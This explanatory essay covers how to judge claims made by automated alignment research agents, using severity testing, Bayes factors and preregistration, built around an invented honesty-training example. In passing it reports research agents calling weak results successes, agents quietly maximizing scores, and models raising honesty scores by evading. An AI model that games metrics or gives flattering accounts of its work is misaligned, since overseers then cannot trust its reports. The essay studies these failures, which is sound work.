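# Severe Tests and Plausible Stories in Automated Alignment Research

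## What automated alignment researchers do and how a research claim is tested

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, and how to find out whether they do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines alignment as a propensity, meaning a model's tendency to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. A propensity differs from a capability because a model may know the right answer to a question and still give a wrong one because it pleases the person asking. Alignment researchers study such failures, along with deception, compliance with harmful requests, and attempts to gain power or access that a task does not require. Much of the practical work is changing how a model is trained to make a failure rarer, and then measuring whether it became rarer.

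Until recently people did nearly all of this work themselves. An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that does it with little human direction. The agent is a language model with tools attached, so it can search the web, write and run code, read the output and decide what to do next. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) and *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describe AARs built with Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026), AI developers now use AI to automate major parts of their internal safety and oversight work.

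### One pass through the research loop

An automated alignment researcher (AAR) starts with a model that shows some failure, and its task is to fix the failure and improve a score. It reads earlier work and proposes a method, usually new training data, a new training objective (the quantity that training increases or decreases), or both.

Next it fine-tunes the model, which means giving further training to a model that already works. This can take little computing power. Chen and colleagues used models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and gave each method about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor. A separate program then tests the trained model on a set of questions and returns the scores. Their program also checked mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following, because a model that refuses everything can look very safe.

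Once the agent has the numbers, it writes an explanation of why the score did or didn't go up, puts the explanation in a report with the method and the numbers, and starts on the next proposal. Chen and colleagues let this cycle run for up to 48 hours, with five agents working in parallel and reading one another's results.

The explanation differs from everything else the loop produces. Anyone with the code can retrain the model, and anyone with the trained model can score it again. A serious bug in the training code often crashes the run, but a wrong explanation does not. It stays in the report, reads well, and influences what the agent tries next.

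### An invented example, and the terms it needs

An invented case will serve as the running example throughout. A researcher asks an AAR to make a small language model more honest. The AAR assembles a new data mix, meaning a new selection of training texts in new proportions, and trains the model on it. The model's score on an honesty test rises from 60 to 64 out of 100, with a standard error of 2 points on the difference. The AAR writes in its report that the new data raised the score by teaching the model to state what it believes.

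The honesty test is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring the answers. The 60 is the *baseline*, the score that the new result has to beat. Here it is the model's score before the agent trained it. This choice of baseline is common, and it has consequences discussed below.

A *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order in which the model sees the texts. Training with the same code and data but a different seed gives a slightly different model, which might score 65 instead of 62, so Chen and colleagues used three seeds when they scored methods that human researchers had proposed.

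The *standard error* is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. A rise of 4 points with a standard error of 2 gives a 95% interval of about 0.1 to 7.9 points. If the true difference were zero, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in 22. So the rise is probably real, but the interval only barely excludes zero.

It also matters which kinds of chance the 2 points cover. If the agent calculated the figure from the test questions alone, it covers the luck of which questions the benchmark happens to contain but not the luck of the seed. If every answer earns full marks or nothing, and the two models answer separate samples of questions, a standard error of 2 points at scores near 60 requires roughly 1,200 questions per model. With 200 questions, about the average size of the benchmarks that Chen and colleagues selected, the standard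 error would be nearly 5 points, and a 4-point rise would be unremarkable. Giving both models the same questions usually lowers the standard error. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Four more terms complete the kit:

- A *held-out test* is data or a benchmark that nobody used to develop the method or to choose among methods. If the agent tuned its data mix against the honesty benchmark for two days, a good score on that benchmark may reflect the tuning, and a fresh test is a better guide.
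- An *ablation* removes or alters one part of a method to see whether the result depends on it. The agent might take out all the texts in which a speaker admits a mistake, train again, and see whether the 4 points survive.
- A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for a property that nobody can measure directly. An honesty score is a proxy for honesty.
- A *trace* is the full record of a run: the agent's reasoning, its tool calls, its code and all the outputs, including those that never made it into the report.

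### Three claims in one sentence

The agent's sentence about its data mix sounds like a single finding. It contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The *score claim* is that the score rose. Researchers can test it directly by using more test questions and more seeds. If five seeds all give scores between 63 and 65, and repeated scoring of the original model stays close to 60, there is little reason to doubt the claim.

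The *cause claim* is that the data mix produced the rise. The trained model has seen the new mix, but it has also had more training than the original. Perhaps half an hour of training on almost any tidy text makes this model's answers longer and more careful, and careful answers score better. A comparison with the original model cannot rule that out. A better baseline is a model that the agent trains on the old mix for just as long, with the same settings. If that model also reaches 64, the score claim still holds, but there is strong evidence against the cause claim.

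The *honesty claim* is that the model became more honest. This claim is the one that matters for alignment, and it can be false even when the other two are true.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) designed *The MASK Benchmark* to measure honesty separately from knowledge. They first give a model a prompt that creates pressure to say something false, such as a request for a press statement where the truth would be awkward. Then they ask it about the same fact several times in neutral terms to establish what it believes. If the statement contradicts the belief, it counts as a lie. The honesty score is the share of cases without a lie. Under this scoring rule, an evasive answer is not a lie, and neither is any answer from a model whose stated belief changes when the neutral question is repeated.

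Suppose the invented benchmark works the same way. The table shows three ways 100 pressured questions could turn out, again with invented numbers.

| | States its belief | Evades, or has no settled belief | Lies | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| After training, more candid | 44 | 20 | 36 | 64 |
| After training, more evasive | 34 | 30 | 36 | 64 |

The bottom row has the same headline numbers, including the 4-point rise in score, but the model states its belief less often than it did before training (34 times, down from 40). The agent's explanation, that the data taught the model to state what it believes, is therefore false in that row.

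A rise to 64 is evidence against the idea that training changed nothing, but it is not evidence for candour over evasion, because it is equally likely under both. More measurement of the same kind will not help. The agent could run fifty seeds and ten thousand questions, shrink the standard error to a fraction of a point, and become nearly certain of the score claim without learning whether training produced candour or evasion.

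Evasion on this scale is plausible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, lied in 26.6% of cases on the real benchmark, which gives it an honesty score of about 73. Yet Ren and colleagues report that none of the models they show was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. At least 27 of those 73 points must therefore have come from answers in which the model evaded, refused or had no consistent belief. The benchmark reasonably doesn't count these answers as lies, and the breakdown is available. But the score becomes misleading when someone reports it alone and treats it as evidence of candour.

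One of the human researchers in the study by Chen and colleagues anticipated this problem. The researcher's proposal for reducing deception includes a check that hedging does not increase, because a model could look safer simply by no longer expressing beliefs, while actually being less honest. Such a check could have produced evidence against the method by exposing a problem that is not visible in the headline score alone.

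The honesty claim could also fail because of the benchmark. Many so-called honesty tests compare a model's answers with the facts, so they mostly measure what the model knows. Across the 27 models that Ren and colleagues studied, accuracy rose strongly with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). If the invented benchmark were a test of facts, a data mix rich in encyclopedia articles might produce the 4-point gain without making the model any more honest. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 53% of the articles gave any evidence that their benchmark measures what it is meant to measure.

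### Why a fluent report does not answer the question

How can a reader tell whether an AAR has severely tested its claim or only offered a plausible story? A *severe* test is one that the claim would probably fail if it were false. A *plausible story* is an explanation that fits the results but has never faced a test it could have failed.

The quality of the writing is a poor guide to whether a claim is true. In the invented case, the agent could write the same confident paragraph about candour whichever row of the table was true, because it had seen only the 64. When a human author gives a clear, detailed account of a mechanism, it has arguably been a weak sign of careful thought, if only because such accounts take effort to write. But a language model can produce one in seconds to explain almost any number.

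Research agents can present failures as successes. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes several months of using agents for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. It notes that a software agent can run a test suite to find out whether its code works, but research has no equivalent check. Goodfire found its agents "biased toward optimism". One described an F1 score of 0.5, a middling result on a classification measure that runs from 0 to 1, as "meaningful signal". Agents also accepted perfect accuracy at face value when a bug had produced it. These are anecdotes from work with older models, without data on how often such errors occurred, and Goodfire expects many of the habits to fade as models improve.

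Reading everything the agents produce is not much of a solution either. Arcadia Impact's *automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026) describes runs in which four to six agents work for about 16 hours and submit a couple of hundred findings, in prose that becomes steadily more filled with private jargon. After one run, the researcher in charge reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work. A closer look at individual agents showed that several had instead been trying to maximize the score.

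Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. They do not measure how often this would happen. Anthropic, which builds such agents, makes a related point in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) that once agents can easily generate and try ideas, the bottleneck in alignment research may move from proposing experiments to making sure the results are trustworthy.

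The invented report is missing a count of how many of the pressured answers state a belief at all, before and after training. If the agent never made that count, and nothing else in its work could have distinguished candour from evasion, then the honesty claim rests on an *untested step*, an assumption that the conclusion needs and that no experiment in the work could have refuted.

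## What makes a test severe

The idea that a claim needs to survive a test it could have failed is most closely associated with the philosopher of science Karl Popper. Popper held that only a risky prediction, one that most possible outcomes would contradict, tests a theory. He thought Freudian psychoanalysis and Marxist sociology offered no such predictions. If a psychoanalyst can explain a personality trait and its absence equally well, observing either one doesn't help show whether the psychoanalyst is right.

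*A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) retells an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl in which the risk of a wrong prediction can be counted. One forecaster predicts that it will rain in Turin on three days next month. Another predicts rain on the third, the fourth and the seventh. A 30-day month has about a billion possible patterns of wet and dry days, of which 4,060 fit the first prediction and one fits the second. Most people would be much more impressed if the second forecaster turned out to be right, because someone with a worthless theory would almost never name the right dates.

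An AAR can likewise make predictions that are more or less likely to fail. "The new data will change the honesty score" is nearly certain to come true, whereas "The score will rise by 3 to 5 points, and the rise will disappear if I remove the texts in which speakers admit mistakes" could easily turn out wrong.

### Mayo's two conditions

Popper left open how to measure the severity of a statistical test. The philosopher Deborah Mayo has spent several decades on that problem, partly with the economist Aris Spanos. According to Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, a claim passes a severe test when two conditions hold:

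1. The data agree with the claim.
2. If the claim were false, the test would very probably have produced data that agree with it less well.

A result can agree with a claim without giving any reason to believe it. In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, Deborah Mayo (1996) imagines an exam meant to show whether a student can recite all fifty US state capitals. Suppose the student can pass by naming one capital, or even by saying anything aloud. A student who knows all fifty will pass, so a pass agrees with the claim. But nearly everyone else will pass too, so a pass is no reason to think the student knows the capitals, though she may. Mayo calls such an exercise "no test at all" when the claim would pass whether it was true or false.

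A test is severe only with respect to a particular claim. Suppose a medical scan almost never misses a disease but also raises the alarm for many healthy people. A clear scan is then good evidence that the patient is healthy, but an alarm is poor evidence that the patient is ill. A detector for deceptive answers that flags nearly everything has the same asymmetry, so whether it is a severe test depends on which conclusion it is supposed to support.

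Mayo's account contains a weak and a strong principle. Under the weak principle, data are not evidence for a claim if the test had little chance of exposing its flaws. Under the strong principle, data are evidence for a claim if the test was very capable of exposing its flaws and exposed few or none. The weak principle is hard to dispute, and a review of Mayo's 2018 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes it as her minimum requirement for any account of evidence. Under this principle alone, the score of 64 in the running example is not evidence for the honesty claim, since a more evasive model would have scored the same.

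The strong principle is more controversial. Popper did not accept it. Mayo and Spanos explain that he thought a theory with a good record "may be true", but that the record does not justify relying on it in future. Cella and Martin (2023), in *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances*, object on different grounds. They argue that an ordinary statistical test can show that data conflict with a hypothesis such as "the treatment does nothing", but that this does not show that the data support an appreciable benefit.

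Mayo replies to Popper with an argument from error. If a procedure would almost certainly have revealed a particular error but did not, researchers have learned that the error is absent. This seems right when the error is specific, such as mistaking chance for an effect. The point about appreciable benefits is also fair, and a good reason to assess each size of benefit separately, as the severity function does.

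### The severity of a 4-point gain

In the running example, the honesty score rose by 4 points, with a standard error of 2. How severely does this result test the claim that the true gain is above 2 points?

If the claim is false, the true gain is 2 points or less. Suppose it is exactly 2. Results from repeated experiments would then form a bell curve centred on 2, with a standard error of 2 points. The observed gain of 4 is one standard error above the centre, so about 84% of those experiments would give a smaller gain. The severity of the claim is therefore 0.84. This is the worst case, because the figure would be higher for any true gain below 2.

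In general, for an observed gain *d* with standard error *s*, the severity of the claim that the true gain exceeds *g* is

SEV(gain > *g*) = P(result ≤ *d*, if the true gain were *g*) = Φ((*d* − *g*) / *s*)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. With *d* = 4 and *s* = 2, this gives:

- gain above 0: Φ(2) ≈ 0.98
- gain above 2: Φ(1) ≈ 0.84
- gain above 4: Φ(0) = 0.50
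- gain above 6: Φ(−1) ≈ 0.16

In *Severe Testing* (2025), Mayo does the same arithmetic for water temperatures, with an observed mean of 152 degrees Fahrenheit and a standard error of 1 degree.

The AAR has therefore tested the claim "the score went up" quite well, but has very poorly tested "the score went up by more than 4 points", the gain it reported. If the true gain were exactly 4, half of all repetitions would show a larger gain and half a smaller one. Mayo recommends that researchers always report at least one claim that the data do *not* support, and "the true gain is larger than the observed gain" is a convenient one.

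This is more informative than the 95% interval of about 0.1 to 7.9 points. The value 5 is well inside that interval, but the claim that the gain exceeds 5 has a severity of only 0.31. The interval contains the values that the data did not reject, and Mayo and Spanos stress that some of them have hardly been tested.

The function also applies to claims that nothing bad happened. Suppose the model's mathematics score falls by 1 point, again with a standard error of 2, and the AAR writes that training did not harm its mathematics. The severity of "the true loss is at most *g*" is the probability of seeing a *larger* loss than 1 point if the true loss were *g*. This is 0.50 for a loss of at most 1 point, 0.69 for at most 2 points, and 0.98 for at most 5 points. So the AAR may say that the model probably did not lose more than 5 points, but not that training did no harm. Mayo and Spanos attribute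 this mistake to an invented Ms Rosy, who reads an insignificant result as proof that any effect is tiny. The mistake is easy to make in alignment research, where a method often has to reduce one failure without causing others.

All these numbers depend on a statistical model, and if the model is wrong, so is the severity. The obvious weak point here is the standard error. If its 2 points cover only the choice of test questions, and changing the seed adds another 2 points of chance error to the difference, the combined standard error is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8. The severity of "above 0" then falls from 0.98 to 0.92, and that of "above 2" from 0.84 to 0.76. Mayo accepts this dependence and calls a calculated severity merely an "indication" until researchers have checked the assumptions behind it. They can often do so with further tests, in this case by training with more seeds. But Mayo and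 Spanos point out that evidence *against* an assumption does not show which alternative is true. If the results are more scattered than the model allows, the cause might be the seeds or something else.

### What changes with more data

A very large sample can make a trivial gain statistically significant. If the AAR used 120,000 questions per model instead of 1,200, the standard error from the questions would shrink from 2 points to 0.2. A gain of 0.4 points would then be as significant as the 4 points were before, and "above 0" would again have a severity of 0.98. But the severity of "above 2" would be practically zero. Mayo and Spanos present this as an advantage of their approach, because an equally significant result from a larger sample indicates a smaller effect, and people often assume the opposite.

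The philosopher Clark Glymour raises a more technical objection in *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior*, showing that severity need not settle down as the sample grows. Suppose the true gain is exactly 2 and the claim is "above 2". The observed gain approaches 2, but the standard error shrinks at the same rate, so the severity remains equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A reader who accepts every claim with a severity above 0.95 will wrongly accept this one 5% of the time, whether the test has a thousand questions or a million. Glymour proposes requiring a higher severity as samples grow.

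The proof is correct, but it assumes that the true value is exactly on the boundary of the claim. As data accumulate, the severity of "above 2" approaches 1 if the true gain is 4, and 0 if the true gain is 1. If the true gain is exactly 2, a reader could wrongly conclude that it is above 2, but that error hardly matters for one claim. A stricter threshold makes more sense when agents produce hundreds of claims and a 5% error rate would leave many false claims in the record.

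### Severity, power and the probability of being right

Severity is easy to confuse with *power*, the probability that a test will give a significant result if there is a true effect of a certain size. Severity depends on the test's result, whereas researchers calculate power before they see the data, usually to decide how large a sample they need.

Suppose the AAR decides in advance to call a gain real if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, or 3.92 points. The table compares the two quantities for observed gains of 4 and 8.

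| Size of gain | Severity of "above this" if 4 observed | Severity of "above this" if 8 observed | Power if the true gain is this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | over 0.99 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.84 | over 0.99 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The power column is the same whatever the AAR observes. With an observed gain of 4, the two quantities move in opposite directions. The test has a power of 0.85 against a true gain of 6, but a result of 4 doesn't show that the gain is that large, because a true gain of 6 would usually have produced a higher result. High power is most useful when a test finds no effect, because a real effect would probably have shown up.

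Mayo and Spanos describe severity as a property of the whole testing procedure, a measure of how well researchers have probed a claim. It is not the probability that the claim is true, and the two can differ widely. In an invented example, a thousand AARs each train one data mix and test it once. Fifty of the mixes really add 4 points and the other 950 add nothing. By chance, about 22 of the useless mixes will show a gain of 4 points or more, as will 25 of the good ones. So nearly half of the gains this large come from mixes that do nothing, even though the claim that the mix's true effect is above 0 has a severity of at least 0.98 each time.

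Critics regard this as a serious gap. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Mayo replies that anyone who infers the probability of one particular claim from the share of true claims in its group commits a "fallacy of instantiating probabilities". That may be a good answer if the question is how well one AAR tested its mix. But a company that has to choose which of the 47 promising mixes to use on a real product still needs to know that almost half of them are worthless, which requires an estimate of how often such ideas work.

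### The Bayesian account

Bayesian statisticians assign probabilities to hypotheses and update them with data. Their usual measure of evidence is the *Bayes factor*, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. A factor of 1 means the data favour neither. On the scale that van Dongen and colleagues use, 3 to 10 is moderate evidence and 10 to 30 is strong. When both hypotheses are exact, the Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio.

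In this framework a vague hypothesis pays a price. Compare three hypotheses about the honesty score with the hypothesis that the true gain is zero, after an observed gain of 4 with a standard error of 2:

- The true gain is exactly 4. The Bayes factor is about 7.4.
- The true gain is somewhere between 3 and 5, with all values equally likely. The factor is about 7.1.
- The true gain is somewhere between 0 and 40, the most that a model starting at 60 could gain, again with all values equally likely. The factor is about 0.9.

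All three are compatible with the result, but the last one spreads its probability over so many outcomes that it assigns slightly less to 4 points than "no gain" does.

Van Dongen and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary trial of two treatments for trauma, which quantifies Popper's idea of risk. A specific hypothesis puts the success rates at 20–30% and 70–80%, while a vague one puts the first rate anywhere below 50% and the second anywhere above it. They compare each hypothesis with a model that allows any pair of rates, using data that match both hypotheses perfectly. With twenty patients per treatment, the vague hypothesis has a Bayes factor of 3.89. The specific one has a Bayes factor of 4.37 with only four patients per treatment, and 16.53 with twenty. Results outside its narrow range would also count much more heavily against it.

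For these Bayesians, a severe test compares specific hypotheses that make clearly different predictions, in an experiment that will probably give strong evidence one way or the other. They also want researchers to calculate beforehand how often the experiment would mislead. In one example, a comparison with 36 people per group would point towards "no effect" 9.6% of the time when a moderate effect exists. With 190 per group, this would happen 0.2% of the time.

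They criticise Mayo's account for lacking any such reward for specific predictions. The criticism has some merit, since the claim with the highest severity in the running example, "above 0", is also the least informative. Mayo answers that a hypothesis is risky only in relation to a test, and that error probabilities already measure this risk. But a high severity does not make a claim interesting. An AAR could get high severities by claiming very little, so a reader should look at how much the agent claimed as well as how well it tested the claim.

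The other complaint is that severity leaves out context. In Mayo's example, a water plant's cooling system normally discharges water at around 150 degrees, and 153 would be an emergency. The measured mean is 152, and the claim that the true mean is above 153 has a severity of only 0.16. If the normal temperature were 100 degrees, the severity of that claim would still be 0.16, although something would clearly have gone very wrong and the plant should act. Mayo replies that a reading 50 standard errors above normal would first make her suspect the thermometer. She also notes that a rule of inferring 153 or more from a reading of 152 would be wrong 84% of the time if the true mean were 153, and that deciding what to do is separate from deciding what the data show.

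The two sides are answering different questions here. The data do not show that the water is above 153 degrees, but the plant should probably act anyway. By Mayo's own severity function, the claim that the water is at most 153 degrees has a severity of 0.84, which is not very reassuring if the alternative is an ecological disaster. Similarly, if an AI system scores just under some danger limit, the lack of severe evidence that it is dangerous does not mean that its safety has been severely tested.

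### Mayo's case against Bayes factors

Mayo's 2025 paper also objects that a Bayes factor compares two hypotheses that may both be wrong. Suppose someone claims that the honesty data add 6 points. The observed gain of 4 points favours this claim over no gain by a factor of about 4.5, which counts as moderate evidence. Yet the claim that the gain is 6 or more has barely been tested, and a gain of 4 fits the data better. Mayo's account avoids the problem by comparing a claim with its complete denial, in this case every gain below 6. A Bayesian can also avoid it by including more alternatives. But someone has to think of doing so, and an agent that wants its result to look good has an incentive to choose a weak alternative.

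Mayo's other argument concerns how researchers obtained the data. An AAR could keep adding test questions and checking the score until the gain reaches two standard errors. If it never runs out of questions, it is certain to get there eventually, even if the true gain is zero. For Mayo this ruins the test, because a false claim was bound to pass. But the Bayes factor is the same as if the AAR had planned that number of questions from the start. Van Dongen and colleagues accept this, and they place severity in the design of the experiment and the choice of hypotheses, before the data come in.

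Bayes factors offer some protection. If a researcher fixes two exact hypotheses before seeing the data and one of them is true, the probability of getting a factor of 10 or more in favour of the wrong one is at most 1 in 10. Mayo grants this but considers the case too special, since most real alternatives cover a range of values and researchers can pick them after looking at the data.

On this point Mayo's account seems better suited to AARs. An agent can try many stopping points and hypotheses in an afternoon, so to judge its final number, a reader has to know what else it would have reported had the number been different. The Bayesian account is the better guide to *choosing* an experiment, because it favors predictions that could fail badly.

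### Claims that come without a probability

The claims so far have been about the size of a number. It is much less clear what "if the claim were false" means for a claim like "The data taught the model to state what it believes."

Soshichi Uchii's *Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity* shows that assessing severity is difficult even in simple cases. A woman says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. Suppose the claim being tested is that she is guessing, and so is right 50% of the time, and the alternatives are that she is right 0, 25, 75 or 100% of the time. She gets one cup right. The probability of this is 0.5 if she is guessing, and it also averages 0.5 across the four alternatives if they are equally likely. Averaging over all the ways a claim could be false can therefore hide large differences between them.

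Mayo avoids averages and requires high severity against each alternative separately. Uchii seems right to reply that this changes the original definition and would require researchers to know all the alternatives in advance. That requirement is harmless for a claim like "the gain is above 2", because the alternatives are all the numbers up to 2, and 2 itself is the hardest to rule out. But nobody can write a complete list of alternatives to a claim about what a model learned.

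Mayo responds by asking smaller questions. The philosopher John Earman had already put a version of this objection to her, using the solar eclipse of 1919. Astronomers measured how far the sun bends starlight, and the result became a famous success for Einstein's general theory of relativity. Earman objected that countless other theories, many not yet thought of, might predict the same bending. Mayo agrees that they might. But the astronomers were testing a claim about the amount of bending, and a theory that predicts the same amount doesn't conflict with that claim. They could therefore test the claim severely while leaving most of Einstein's theory untested.

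The honesty claim can be split into smaller questions in the same way. One is whether the model states its belief more often than before training. In the previous section's invented table, the rate rose from 40% to 44% if the model had become more candid and fell to 34% if it had become more evasive. With 1,200 questions per model, the standard error of the change would be about 2 points. If evasion had lowered the true rate to 34%, the probability of observing 44% or more would be less than one in a million. This count is therefore a severe test of candour against that amount of evasion, whereas the headline score has no severity against it.

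When no such calculation is possible, Mayo and Spanos allow a rough judgement, like a teacher's sense of how hard an exam is. An AAR can at least list the rival explanations it knows of and estimate whether each would have produced the same result, though the judgement will be less reliable if the list omits a plausible rival.

Breaking a claim up creates a further problem, which the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises. Severe tests of the parts do not add up to a severe test of the whole, because each extra part is another chance to be wrong. If three claims have each passed a test that passes a false claim 2% of the time, the chance of at least one such error can be as high as 6%. Mayo responds that several independent lines of evidence can make an overall conclusion more secure than any of its parts, but the reviewer objects that she does not say when this happens. Independence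 is the obvious thing to check, since three experiments by one AAR on one small model with one benchmark could easily share a flaw, which would make their agreement much weaker evidence than it appears.

### Questions to ask about an agent's experiment

These definitions lead to a short list of questions that a reader, or the agent itself, can put to any experiment:

1. What exactly is the claim, including its size?
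2. If the claim is false, what might be true instead?
3. Which possible results would have counted against the claim?
4. How probable was a result at least this favourable under each of the alternatives?
5. Does that probability take account of everything the agent did, including when it stopped and what else it tried?
6. Has anyone checked the assumptions behind the numbers, especially what the standard error covers?
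7. What is the nearest stronger claim that the result does not support?

Mayo and her Bayesian critics would both ask the first three questions and want the assumptions checked. They also agree that a good fit is weak evidence when the alternatives would have fitted just as well. For question 4, though, a Bayesian would use only the probability of the actual result, not that of more favourable results that did not occur. They disagree most about question 5, because Mayo needs the answer to interpret the data, while van Dongen and colleagues need it only to plan the experiment. Question 7 comes from Mayo, and a Bayesian would probably ask instead how specific the agent's prediction was.

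Some statisticians combine the two approaches. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (Gelman, Haig and colleagues, 2019) describes Andrew Gelman's practice of building a model with Bayesian methods and then trying hard to refute it. An AAR could similarly use Bayes factors to choose an experiment whose outcome would distinguish candour from evasion, then report how severely the result tested each claim.

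## Explanations written after the result, and preregistration

In the running example, the AAR wrote its explanation after seeing the score of 64. Philosophers call this *accommodation*, which means building or adjusting a hypothesis to fit results already seen. In a *prediction*, the hypothesis comes first, and the result can still contradict it.

Whether evidence existed before a hypothesis matters less than whether anyone used it to build that hypothesis. Evidence that nobody used this way is *use-novel* for the hypothesis. Suppose the AAR's trace contains all 1,200 answers, but the agent read only the total score before writing that the model had learned to state its beliefs. The share of answers that state a belief is still use-novel, so counting those answers would be a fair test.

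*HARKing*, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", means presenting a hypothesis devised to fit the results as if it had come before them. An AAR would be HARKing if it designed its data mix to make the model more polite, noticed that honesty had risen, and reported that it had set out to test an idea about honesty. Readers would wrongly believe that the idea had passed a test it could have failed. An AAR that says it thought of the explanation afterwards is not HARKing, though its explanation may be no better tested.

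### The case against accommodated evidence

The argument that accommodated evidence tests nothing goes like this:

1. The AAR built its hypothesis to fit the result.
2. Whatever the result had been, the AAR would have built a hypothesis to fit it.
3. So its hypothesis was certain to agree with the result.
4. A test that a hypothesis is certain to pass, whether true or false, is not severe. The result is therefore no evidence for the hypothesis.

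The second premise is often true of language models, which can explain almost any score. The weak point is the move from step 3 to step 4. In step 3, the procedure always ends with some hypothesis that fits, but the test is not severe only if the procedure would often end with a *false* hypothesis.

The 95% interval from the running example shows the difference. The AAR formed the hypothesis "the true gain is between 0.1 and 7.9 points" only after observing a gain of 4. If it had observed a gain of 10, it would have written "between 6.1 and 13.9" instead. The interval is certain to fit the data, but if the standard error is right, intervals built this way miss the true value only 5% of the time. A hypothesis built entirely from the data can therefore pass severely on the same data. The same is often true in debugging. If a score drops to zero and the agent opens the output file and finds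 it empty, it doesn't need a second experiment to establish that the file is empty.

Mayo and Spanos do not require the hypothesis in a severe test to be named in advance. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*, quotes their remark that it is "not necessarily predesignated".

The AAR's explanation about candour does much worse. Suppose five explanations would each predict a rise of about 4 points, only one is true, and the AAR picks the one that reads best. If good style has nothing to do with truth, the AAR will pick a false explanation four times out of five, and the explanation it picks will always fit the score. The four-step argument reaches the right conclusion here, but the reason is the high rate of false explanations, not the order of events.

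The reason for a choice can matter as well. Rubin discusses an example from Mayo and the statistician David Cox, in which a researcher plans to fit a straight line to two variables but, after seeing the data, fits it to their logarithms. The error rate needs correcting if the researcher switched because the second result was more significant, but not if they switched because the logarithms lie closer to a straight line. When the logarithms are both closer to a line and more significant, a reader has to know the motive, which critics of Mayo's approach describe as "locked up in the scientist's head". The motive may be easier to find for AARs than for people, because the trace records some of their reasoning, although what an agent writes down is not necessarily what drove its choice.

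### The dispute over preregistration

A *preregistration* is a dated record of the hypothesis and the analysis, made before anyone sees the results. The psychologist Daniël Lakens defends the practice in Mayo's terms. In a passage that Rubin quotes, he says it allows others to "transparently evaluate the capacity of a test to falsify a prediction". On this view, the record helps readers judge how severe the test was but doesn't make the test more severe.

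Suppose a researcher registers three tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and publishes only the one that gives a significant result. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, so the minimum severity that the procedure can offer falls from 0.95 to 0.86. A reader without the registration record would see one test and assume 0.95. Lakens and his colleagues add that vague plans reveal much less, and that a plan should ideally include code that analyses the data and evaluates the result automatically. Many human researchers would find this demanding, but an AAR writes such code anyway.

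Rubin accepts that a precise and binding plan helps readers judge severity as Mayo defines it. His first objection is that it doesn't help on Popper's definition, although Lakens and others have also appealed to Popper. Popper measured the severity of a test as

P(evidence, given the hypothesis and background knowledge) / P(evidence, given background knowledge alone)

If a gain of 3 to 5 points is 20% probable given background knowledge and 80% probable given the hypothesis, the severity is 80/20, or 4, whether the researcher wrote the hypothesis last year or five minutes after seeing the result.

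Popper also required tests to be "sincere". Rubin explains that sincerity depends on the test rather than the researcher's motives. The evidence should be improbable given background knowledge alone, and the hypothesis should compete with an accepted rival that predicts something different. Other scientists can check both conditions from the published claim, so even a cherry-picked hypothesis can pass a sincere test.

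Mayo replies that someone who cherry-picks is not sincerely looking for flaws. She argues that Popper's approach relies on the judgement of people with pet theories to catch this. Rubin answers that the judgement is collective, so scientists don't need to be free of bias as long as they have different biases and are keen to criticize one another.

Rubin's case is persuasive as a reading of Popper. Popper's conditions would also expose the weakness of the honesty claim without preregistration, since candour and evasion both predict a score of 64. But the appeal to scientists' different biases is much less reassuring when the scientists are five copies of the same language model.

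The second objection is compatible with Mayo's definition and concerns researchers who depart from their plans. Advocates of preregistration often call it "a plan, not a prison". A researcher might register Student's *t*-test, a standard comparison of two averages, then find that one group's results are much more spread out than the other's and switch to Welch's version, which allows for this. The switch is good practice, but Mayo's error rates measure how often a procedure would go wrong over many repetitions, and other samples would call for other departures. Rubin argues that nobody can say how many different tests the procedure contains, so nobody can calculate its error rate. This applies even to a study that followed its plan exactly, if different data would have led the researcher to depart from it.

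Departures from preregistered plans are common. Rubin cites reviews that found at least one departure in 59% to 93% of preregistered psychology studies, 84% of neuroscience articles and 87% of trials of exercise for cancer patients.

Lakens replies that other researchers can judge a departure by asking which alternative analyses were defensible and what results they would have given. Rubin objects that this covers only the sample at hand, not the departures that other samples would have required. Mayo has suggested calculating error rates only for the experiment that took place, but Rubin responds that repetitions of that experiment would sometimes need changes too. Forbidding all changes doesn't solve the problem either, because the researcher would then have to use an unsuitable test on some samples.

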